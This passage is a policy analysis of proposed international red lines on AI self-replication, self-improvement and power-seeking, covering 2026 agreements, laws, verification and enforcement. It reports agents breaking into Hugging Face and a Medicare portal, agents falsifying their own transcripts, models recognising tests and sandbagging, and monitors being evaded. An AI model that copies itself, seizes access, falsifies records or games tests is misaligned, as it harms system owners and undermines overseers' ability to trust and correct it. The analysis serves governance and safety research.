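AI companies may gain from alarming stories about their own products. The magazine Prospect argues that their warnings are partly sincere and partly publicity, because a warning label implies that a tool is powerful. It cites the scholar Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's claims about its technology and so helps to advertise it. This is a good reason to be careful with company executives' predictions, but a weaker reason to doubt the incidents. Hugging Face reported the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and the Australian government announced the Medicare breach. Outside investigators read more than a thousand transcripts of the July attack, though OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

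Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) advises readers to take a warning from Anthropic seriously, but not to use it as cover for entrenching American AI laboratories or escalating rivalry with China. The same concern applies to a red line on power-seeking, because China would have little reason to accept one that in practice protected American companies from competition.

The July breach happened under unusual conditions, since OpenAI was running a hacking test with fewer safeguards than its customers' products have. OpenAI later found that the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test more than a hundredfold. But agents now do an enormous number of tasks. If 3% of agents misbehaved in the test and 0.03% did so with the extra protection, a million equally difficult tasks would still produce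 300 cases. Test conditions are also hard to blame for the Medicare breach, since that agent was doing health research.

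## What governments and companies have agreed to

Between 21 September and 9 November 2026, after the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches became public, governments and companies signed four new agreements on advanced AI. None prohibits AI systems from copying themselves, improving themselves or gathering power, and none carries a legal penalty. The Global Call asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of the year, but as of 5 December they had not done so. They had also not met the smaller goals its organisers suggested, because none of the four agreements invites negotiations on red lines or opens treaty talks.

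Binding rules in the European Union and California require developers to look for and manage these dangers, but largely let developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The promises from Seoul

The oldest promises still in use come from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu AI, and four more companies joined later. Each company agreed to name thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if its safeguards could not keep the risk below them.

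That is a promise to stop, and the 2026 agreements contain nothing as strong. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the commitments do not list the dangers those thresholds must cover, so a company could leave out replication and still comply.

At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union did name replication. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, they recognised that AI could pose severe risks by evading human oversight, for example through autonomous replication "without explicit human approval or permission". The wording is close to the list scientists wrote in Beijing two months earlier. The United States signed the statement, but China did not.

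The ministers only recognised a risk and planned to work on shared thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The declaration from that summit contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

### The leaders' call for control

The first agreement of autumn 2026 was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. The signatories noted that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They made three requests:

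- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional bodies should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to trusted testing.
- UN members should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

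These leaders came closest to red lines when they asked for an institution. Under their plan, crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting, but they did not propose what the thresholds should be or what the meeting could order. Their request for mandatory testing was more firmly worded, but they addressed it to companies, which cannot make testing mandatory for their rivals. An AI system that copied itself without approval would clearly violate the principle of human control, but the principle does not require anyone to respond.

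The list published on 21 September has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. Press reports put the number of countries at 21 or 22. The list stayed open, and by 28 September campaigners counted at least 27 heads of state and government.

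*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent from the Global Call. Their absence matters more than the names on the call, because most companies that build the most advanced models are based in those countries. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. Any agreement will probably come after the Global Call's deadline.

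Two days later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council at the meeting where Bengio asked for licensing. According to Aguirre's *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute (2026), they called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. The day before the briefing, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The companies' requests have not led to a binding rule, although the signatories of the Paris declaration later cited the meeting as groundwork for that declaration.

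### The United States and China

When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 24 September, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which calls the subject "super intelligence". The Trump administration uses that term for AI in general, so the dialogue is not limited to systems more capable than people.

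If an agent copied itself from a server in Virginia to one in Shanghai, a quick warning through an incident channel would let Chinese officials look for the copy before it spread. But a government can send a warning only if it knows about the incident. OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, and Australia learned of the June break-in at its Medicare portal months later. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements as of 17 November did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

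The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, outlined further plans on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Testing methods matter for red lines because the two countries could hardly enforce a common limit on replication if they measured it differently. But exchanging methods does not commit either country to act on the results.

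After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement is broader than the two countries' 2024 understanding, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it is less precise, because Bessent spoke of "major" military operations without defining them. It limits how armed forces may use AI, so an agent that spread through civilian computers would not breach it.

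BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) suggested a broader deal, reporting that the leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Bessent mentioned safeguards other than human involvement but gave no details, so this is weak evidence of any limit on AI behaviour.

American officials have been fairly open about why they refuse international rules. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep American leadership. Bessent told CNBC that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In May he had defended voluntary measures, saying that the companies had been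 good partners and that the government did not want to stifle innovation (Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*).

Bessent's argument about cyberattacks is a weak case against a shared limit on replication. A lead in AI does not stop copies of an open-weight model from spreading, and American computers would be as exposed as Chinese ones. The argument makes more sense against a limit on self-improvement, which would slow the leader and might let its rival catch up.

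China's absence from both the leaders' call and the Paris declaration is harder to explain, because its leader asks for cooperation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi, in Shenzhen, called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control.

One possible reason is that China wants something in return. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, reports that the first official US-China dialogue on AI, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted an end to controls on chip exports. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

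The next chance for the two leaders comes in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories presented it as "morally binding" and left open turning it into law, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms more critically, as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

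The accord does set deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, which is also the Global Call's deadline for red lines. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors should be in place.

The audits could still help against power-seeking. An auditor might have asked why OpenAI failed to act on signs, weeks before the Hugging Face attack, that its models were breaking out of their test environments. But auditors can only compare what a company does with what it is supposed to do. Since the accord does not forbid replication, self-improvement or power-seeking, a company whose agent does any of them could pass if its controls met the standard.

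### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and early press reports gave the same numbers. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

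The Dutch list has only nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Japan's Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one, and neither government explains why. The declaration is still open to new signatories.

Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris declaration and the White House accord, so the two agreements cover rather different companies.

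The Paris signatories promise a common framework for testing the most advanced models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They also want faster warnings about serious incidents, including "AI control incidents", and protection for employees who raise concerns. They do not mention replication, self-improvement or power-seeking.

The promise most relevant to AI agents is the developers' commitment to reliable ways of shutting down models "within their control", including models still in training or used only in-house. This would apply to the July attack, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal test. The promise does not cover the worst case, in which an agent has copied itself to somebody else's computer, because the copy is no longer within the developer's control.

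CeSIA, one of the Global Call's organisers, complained that the text was too weak, and the wording supports this criticism. Developers promise to help independent evaluators only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that gives evaluators little access now could continue to do so. The signatories agree only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. Stanciuc also notes that the text contains no shared risk limits.

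The signatories argue that no state or company can manage these risks alone, and that results in testing and incident reporting are needed now. Macron said that all the participants had made commitments on these priorities. Several campaigners for stronger rules signed, including Bengio's organisation LawZero and AI Safety Connect, which had joined CeSIA in September to demand limits on recursive self-improvement.

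CeSIA is right that the declaration sets no limit on AI, so it should not be counted as a red line. But the shutdown promise is specific enough for outsiders to ask each company what it has built, and OpenAI and Anthropic made that promise even though their own government did not sign.

### The nearest binding law

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal limit on loss of control. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. This category normally includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how developers can meet these legal requirements.

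Companies that follow the Code must always assess four risks, including loss of control. The Code describes this as people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-replication, self-improvement and power-seeking among the ways it could arise. No international agreement of 2026 covers all three.

A signatory to the Code defines levels of risk for its own models and decides which are acceptable. If a model's risk is unacceptable, the company must act, for example by withholding the model or withdrawing it from the market. If a model copies its own weights out of the company, the company must report the breach within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

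The Commission has had the power to fine these developers since August 2026. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros, that is

0.03 × 20 billion = 600 million euros.

By comparison, the maximum fine for uses the Act bans, such as social scoring, is 7% or 35 million euros. This fits the Act's general approach, which bans certain human uses outright but treats dangerous behaviour by a model as a risk for its developer to manage. The Act also exempts models that companies use purely for internal processes, with some exceptions. This is a serious gap for self-improvement, because a model that helps to build its successor might never go on sale.

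California's Senate Bill 53 applies in full to developers that have annual revenue above 500 million dollars and have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. These developers must assess catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". They must also explain how they manage the risk that a model used internally will get around their oversight.

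Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer outside a test to escape monitoring, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. A developer breaks the law if it hides a reportable incident or ignores its own published plan, but not just because its model copied itself.

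China's AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance and carries no penalties. The country's cybersecurity standards committee issued it in September 2024 and updated it a year later. The first version warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, replicate itself and seek power. The Chinese and European documents identify much the same dangers, which suggests that disagreement about the risks is not the main obstacle to a shared red line.

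| Instrument | Who signed or issued it | Force | Replication, self-improvement and power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 20 developers, including some from China | Voluntary | Each company chooses which risks to cover |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Political | Names unapproved replication as a severe risk |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | At least 20 countries and the European Commission, without the US or China | Political | Names none; AI must stay under human control |
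| US–China arrangements, September and November 2026 | The US and China | Political | None; incident warnings and human involvement in military decisions |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Trump and six American companies | Voluntary | None; internal controls and audits |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | Voluntary | Names loss of control only |
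| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The EU; most leading Western developers signed the Code | Law, with a voluntary Code | All three are risks to assess and manage |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | California | Law | Developers must assess and report loss of control |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | China's cybersecurity standards committee | Guidance | Names replication and power-seeking as risks |

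### How company rules treat replication

The Seoul commitments and the European Code both leave developers to set the thresholds, so the companies' own rules determine much of what they must do in practice. Replication used to be more prominent in those rules.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, treated early signs of autonomous replication as a reason for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint" for autonomous abilities, which would lead to more testing but not automatically to stricter safeguards. Its main thresholds for autonomy now concern AI research. Anthropic's announcement in November showed that the company can cross its research threshold and continue.

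Google DeepMind made a similar change. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, had a critical level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. The company dropped that level in 2025. The September 2025 version instead covers models that can speed up or automate AI research, and models whose reasoning and stealth might let them undermine human control.

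OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 put autonomous replication among its "research categories", which the company studies without setting thresholds. The framework treated self-improvement much more strictly. A model reaches the critical level if it can do AI research better than top human scientists, or if for several months it produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that level until it had defined adequate safeguards. This is the closest thing to a red line in any of the three companies' rules, though work may resume afterwards. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

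These changes are defensible, since METR also gave a separate replication threshold low priority in 2024. But the companies lowered the priority of replication shortly before the 2026 experiments showed complete chains of copying. If a model spread across several poorly protected servers in a test, that alone would not trigger a halt at OpenAI or Google DeepMind under the versions described here.

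### A proposal to limit capability itself

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, in which AI laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits would rise over time, and a laboratory could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability, whereas the White House uses it to mean AI in general.

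Their proposed measure, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist and Global Call signatory Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. It expresses how well a model predicts text. Suppose the next two words in a document are "red" and "line", and a model had given them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Its perplexity on those words is

(1/2 × 1/8)^(−1/2) = 4,

which means that on average it was as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Developers already calculate this figure during training, and it is much easier to define than undue power.

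Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that the limit would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success. A laboratory could then make its models much more capable without improving their perplexity.

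Kaplan's objections are especially strong for AI agents. The ability to break into a server, keep track of a long task and recover from mistakes depends heavily on training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. A cap on perplexity could therefore leave an agent's ability to replicate almost unrestricted. It would also not affect the smaller open-weight models that researchers have already used to make working copies, because those are well behind the frontier that Altman and Brockman want to limit.

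The proposal is more useful for slowing self-improvement. If each generation of models helps to build the next, a shared limit would force a pause at a known point, whether people or AI did the research. Two rivals have now published figures on the same measure, which gives them a starting point for choosing a better measure. As of 5 December, they had not agreed on a limit.

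## Verifying and enforcing a red line

An international ban on AI systems copying themselves or gaining power without permission would require both verification and enforcement. Verification means that someone other than the developer checks whether the limit is being kept, which includes noticing a breach and tracing it to a system and the people responsible for it. Enforcement means stopping the breach and giving other developers a reason to prevent the next one.

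If a regulator cannot tell whose agent broke into a hospital's computers, it cannot fine anybody, and a developer who knows that has less reason to be careful. Researchers have focused mostly on detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for checking and enforcing international AI agreements, but leaves open how to respond when inspectors find a violation and what response would deter one.

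### What a test can prove

The most common way to look for a dangerous ability is an evaluation, a test in which the system attempts a task that requires it. One success proves that the system has the ability, but a system that has it can still fail, partly by chance.

In Palisade Research's replication experiments, for example, GPT-5 failed in all 47 runs that it did not refuse. Let *q* be its chance of success in one run. The probability of 47 failures in a row is (1 − *q*)⁴⁷, which falls to 5% only when *q* reaches about 6%. By the usual statistical standard, then, the result is compatible with any success rate up to about 6%. An agent with that rate that made 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once:

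1 − 0.94¹⁰⁰ = 0.998.

More runs would reduce this uncertainty, but the tests may also have understated what the system can do. Better instructions, extra tools or a little more training can let a system succeed at a task it had failed, and some systems may underperform on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. A system could behave worse than anything its testers find. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests missed how readily its GPT-4o model flattered users, and after release the model affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

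Testers can get closer to the worst case by removing a model's refusal behavior, giving it tools or slightly altering its weights. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can do the same. Casper and colleagues report that developers seldom test how dangerous an open-weight model becomes after someone retrains it for harm.

A test of power-seeking has to measure how likely an agent is to seek power, since almost any competent agent can use a password it should not have. The main problem with measuring this is evaluation awareness, a system's ability to recognise a test and change its behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, found that Claude 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that Apollo's evaluations could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

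A calculation shows how much evidence this can destroy. Suppose an inspector thinks an agent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, where an unsafe agent takes access it should not have in 10% of tasks. She sets it 50 test tasks, and it behaves well in all of them. An unsafe agent that never recognised a test would have passed with probability

0.9⁵⁰ = 0.005,

so she can be more than 99% confident that the agent is safe. Now suppose that an unsafe agent would recognise nine tests in ten and behave well in those. It would misbehave in only 1% of the test tasks and pass all 50 with probability

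0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61.

After fifty clean tests, the probability that the agent is unsafe is 0.61 / (1 + 0.61), or 38%, down only 12 percentage points from 50%. If an unsafe agent would recognise every test, no number of clean tests would change the probability.

Testers can respond by removing the cues that reveal a test and by monitoring systems in real use. But monitoring can only detect behavior such as collecting passwords after an agent has been deployed.

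### Audits, reports and logs

An auditor can examine a developer's records and working methods as well as its model. For replication, the auditor might ask whether the company would notice if its model weights were copied out of its systems, and who would be alerted if this happened at night. For power-seeking, the auditor can compare the access an agent had permission to use with the access it used. This comparison does not depend on how the agent behaves in a test.

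Verifying a red line from a developer's records depends on those records being accurate. In the Hugging Face breach, some of OpenAI's agents wrote false entries into their own transcripts, so a developer would have to keep its logs where its agents cannot write to them. Monitoring an agent's written reasoning can also be unreliable. Casper and colleagues warn that a system trained against a monitor of its reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing.

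Auditors also need access that doesn't make them a security risk. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the auditor never sees the model's weights and the developer never learns exactly which tests the auditor ran, so the developer could not prepare the model for them. Researchers know how to build such systems, but developers have been slow to use them, and audits of a whole organisation's safety practices are still uncommon.

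Incident reports are stronger evidence than tests in one respect, because they describe real events. Casper and colleagues compare them to the accident data that rival aircraft manufacturers share. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and it may have reasons to keep quiet. Employees can help by reporting what the company withholds. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programmes simple enough to set up now, although how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to their employer. Whistleblowers are more useful when a company deliberately breaks a rule than when an agent copies itself without anybody noticing.

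### Watching the chips

Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Many verification proposals therefore focus on hardware, which is easier to count than software. Large data centres are also hard to hide.

Some verification tools already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 hardware-related mechanisms. Inspectors can visit data centres today, cloud companies can check their billing records, and electricity meters can show roughly how heavily a site is being used. Software can also recognise AI training from a computer cluster's activity, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests with cooperative users. Nobody has systematically measured its accuracy when users disguise their work. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), users or AI models might trick such software much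 as they trick chatbot filters.

The most useful tools for a treaty are the least ready. These include meters inside chips that count calculations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and off-switches built into the hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. On that estimate, a programme that began in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034.

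Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. Three use technology: security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as electricity use. The others are whistleblowing, interviews with staff, and intelligence gathering. Baker and colleagues think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, but that developers could probably get round the technical methods until research has advanced considerably. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about the near term, because physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology. This is plausible for two governments that really want an agreement, but a government that is reluctant to agree will probably be even more reluctant to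 let in foreign inspectors.

Inspectors also have to find the data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten measure their size in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s uses around 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling equipment that satellites can see. Detection is much harder below that size. In one study's sample, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and none of the smaller ones. A cluster of 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner could deliberately hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

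The smallest site that satellites reliably detect is far too large for verifying a replication line. If one copy of a large model needs eight chips, a site with 10,000 chips could run 1,250 copies and still be below that size. Copies could also spread over many small sites, and some open-weight models need only one chip. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to thousands of chips running for months, which would cover training a new frontier model but not a handful of runaway copies. Monitoring chips therefore suits a limit on self-improvement much better than one on replication.

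Metering computation helps even less with power-seeking, because counting an agent's calculations can't show whether the agent had permission to open a file. The table shows what each method can contribute.

| Method | Replication line | Power-seeking line | Ready in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Can prove the ability but not rule it out | Weak if the system recognises the test | In wide use, but unreliable for ruling out danger |
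| Audits | Show whether a developer could detect copying | Compare an agent's permissions with its actions | Partly; few auditors examine whole organisations |
| Incident reports and whistleblowers | Reveal copying that somebody has noticed | Reveal misuse of access that somebody has noticed | Yes |
| Cloud billing records | Reveal unexpected use of rented machines | Reveal unexpected spending on computing | Yes, within each cloud company |
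| Satellites and electricity data | Find large sites but miss small groups of copies | Almost nothing | Yes, above about 10,000 chips |
| Meters and proofs built into chips | Could check what large clusters are running | Almost nothing | No; more than five years away |

### Tracing a breach

Once investigators find an unauthorised copy, they need to know which model it is and who set it running. Developers can mark a model by giving its text a faint statistical pattern or by hiding a signature in its weights. Researchers can also try to work out which earlier model a system came from. Casper and colleagues think these methods are useful even though people can defeat them. It is not yet clear how well the marks survive retraining.

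Identifying the model that a copy came from leads investigators to one company if the model is closed and commercial. Anybody could have downloaded an open-weight model, so investigators would have to find the person responsible through other evidence, such as the account that rented the first server. Cloud companies could help by checking who their customers are, though Ansari notes that a customer whom one company turns away can split the work among several others.

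A similar idea is to give each agent a digital credential that shows whom it works for. Agent developers increasingly agree on this approach, but some popular agents ignore even the text file that lists which pages of a website automated visitors should leave alone. An agent that breaks into a computer is also unlikely to present its credential. The credentials would work better if websites and banks refused to deal with agents that lacked them.

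Tracing a power-seeking breach usually means finding out who gave the agent its access and who should have been monitoring it. A rule could require one named party to keep records of this, to stop the parties from blaming one another. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement can make the refusal itself a breach. Under a similar AI rule, a company that could not account for its agent's access would already be in breach.

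### Stopping a breach

The difficulty of stopping a replicating system depends on where its copies are. A cloud company can suspend the account running them, as cloud companies already do with customers who break their terms. But the company can act only on its own machines, and the copies may have moved to a provider in another country.

Chips with built-in off-switches would reach further. In one design that Ansari describes, each chip slows to 1% of its normal speed unless its licence is regularly renewed. This would take years of engineering. It also raises a political objection, because whoever issues the licences could switch off another country's computers. Some designers would therefore require several governments to approve. Koopmanschap and Barten regard cutting the power as a reliable last resort in data centres that inspectors already monitor. None of these measures would remove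 a copy of an AI from somebody's television box. The owner would have to delete it.

To stop an agent that has gathered power, its operator has to end the program and take back what the agent gained. The operator must change any passwords the agent collected, and find and shut down any accounts it opened or other agents it started. This is much easier if the agent had little access to begin with. Casper and colleagues include limited access and the ability to interrupt an agent among their ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

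### The Venice design

IDAIS's Venice plan would combine these tasks by requiring developers to convince their national authorities that their systems would not cross the Beijing lines. Authorities would set early-warning thresholds at levels of ability that suggest a model may be close to a line. Models below them would need only limited testing.

Above these thresholds, a developer would need a safety case strong enough to convince the scientific community, and states could require independent experts to approve it before the developer continued training or released the model. Outside auditors would have access to staff, systems and records. Checks would continue after release and could include software that shuts a model down when it operates in conditions its safety case does not cover.

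To prepare for failure, governments' safety authorities would also meet in an international body and agree on registering models, reporting incidents, making emergency plans and setting tripwires, which are warning signs that lead to an agreed response. The same body could later check whether each country was applying the rules. The main penalty, which the scientists had already suggested in Beijing, is to make market access depend on compliance.

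They also wanted governments and philanthropists to pay for independent research on verification. In the version Noema published, the funds would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development, while IDAIS's own text gives the target only as a "significant fraction".

Denying market access is a good penalty because it can affect a company whose own government does nothing. The plan is weaker where it relies on national authorities. A government that badly wants its companies to win a race may accept a poor safety case, and it is unclear how China and the United States would check each other's regulators. This is one reason civil-society groups asked in September 2026 for an independent authority with the power to verify thresholds. Such an authority would have less reason to favour one country's companies, but it could stop a training run only if the country hosting the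 computers allowed it.

### What a fine deters

A developer that considers breaking a rule on purpose, for instance by releasing a model without approval, can compare what it would gain with what it expects to lose. If the gain is *G*, the penalty is *F* and the probability of having to pay is *p*, the penalty deters only if

*pF* > *G*.

Consider a developer with annual revenue of 68 billion dollars that faces a fine of 3%, the maximum the EU can impose on developers of general-purpose models. The fine is 2.04 billion dollars. If the probability of paying it is 0.3, the expected cost is

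0.3 × 2.04 billion = 0.61 billion dollars,

or a little over three days' revenue. A breach worth 1% of a year's revenue, 0.68 billion, would pay.

The 0.3 in this illustration depends on each of the earlier tasks. If a regulator has a 60% chance of detecting a breach, a 70% chance of then tracing it and a 70% chance of winning the case, the overall probability is

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.29.

Better verification raises *p*, but even if punishment were certain, it would deter only breaches worth less than 2.04 billion dollars. To deter a breach worth a tenth of annual revenue when *p* is 0.3, the penalty would have to exceed 22.7 billion dollars, a third of the company's revenue. Excluding the company from markets would come closer to a penalty of that size. Losing a fifth of its sales for a year would cost it 13.6 billion dollars in revenue, or an expected loss of about 4.1 billion when *p* is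 0.3.

A company does not usually choose to have its agent copy itself or collect passwords. In those cases the fine has to work by making the company spend more on safeguards. Suppose better safeguards would cut the yearly chance of a breach from 10% to 2%. With an expected cost of 0.61 billion per breach, they would save the company

0.08 × 0.61 billion = 49 million dollars

a year in expected fines. On the fine alone, it would have no reason to spend more than that. Its reputation, lawsuits and the cost of repairing the damage would add to the sum, so real companies have stronger reasons for caution than this calculation implies. But a criminal who releases a self-copying open-weight model may have no revenue to fine.

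### Why the proof has to come first

A fine cannot undo a loss of control, and the threat of one might do little to prevent it. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so if an accident did ten trillion dollars of damage and the company was worth one trillion, its owners would bear at most a tenth of the loss. The threat of a fine would also do little to deter executives who already expected a loss of control to ruin their company.

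This is the strongest reason to demand proof before deployment, as regulators do for aircraft. For AI, the proof may have to come before training finishes, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before release.

Nobody can yet provide very strong proof. Casper and colleagues write that established evaluation methods cannot give high-confidence estimates of a model's worst-case risks, and that methods for quantifying safety are impractical for the most advanced systems. If authorities applied the Venice standard strictly, few of today's most capable models would probably pass, and the rule would work as a moratorium. If they relaxed it, they might approve a dangerous system because of a well-written argument.

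Supporters of strict rules could accept the moratorium and say that developers should solve the problem first. A government that wants the benefits of AI sooner would probably prefer to require stricter proof for systems that have wide access and can act for long periods, and to apply lighter rules to bounded ones.

### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models weaken all of these measures, because a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The best ones are also only months behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by taking an open model's score on an index of general ability and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177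 days behind.

These figures do not measure replication directly, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Still, they give a rough idea of how long governments have to respond. If a closed model shows a dangerous new ability at release, an open-weight model with similar general ability might follow about three months later.

Governments could require developers to test open-weight models for deliberate misuse before publishing them and to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, filtering out text on biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as methods applied after the main training did. Filtering would probably work less well for replication, because copying files and managing servers are ordinary skills that appear throughout the material models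 use to learn programming.

### Competition law

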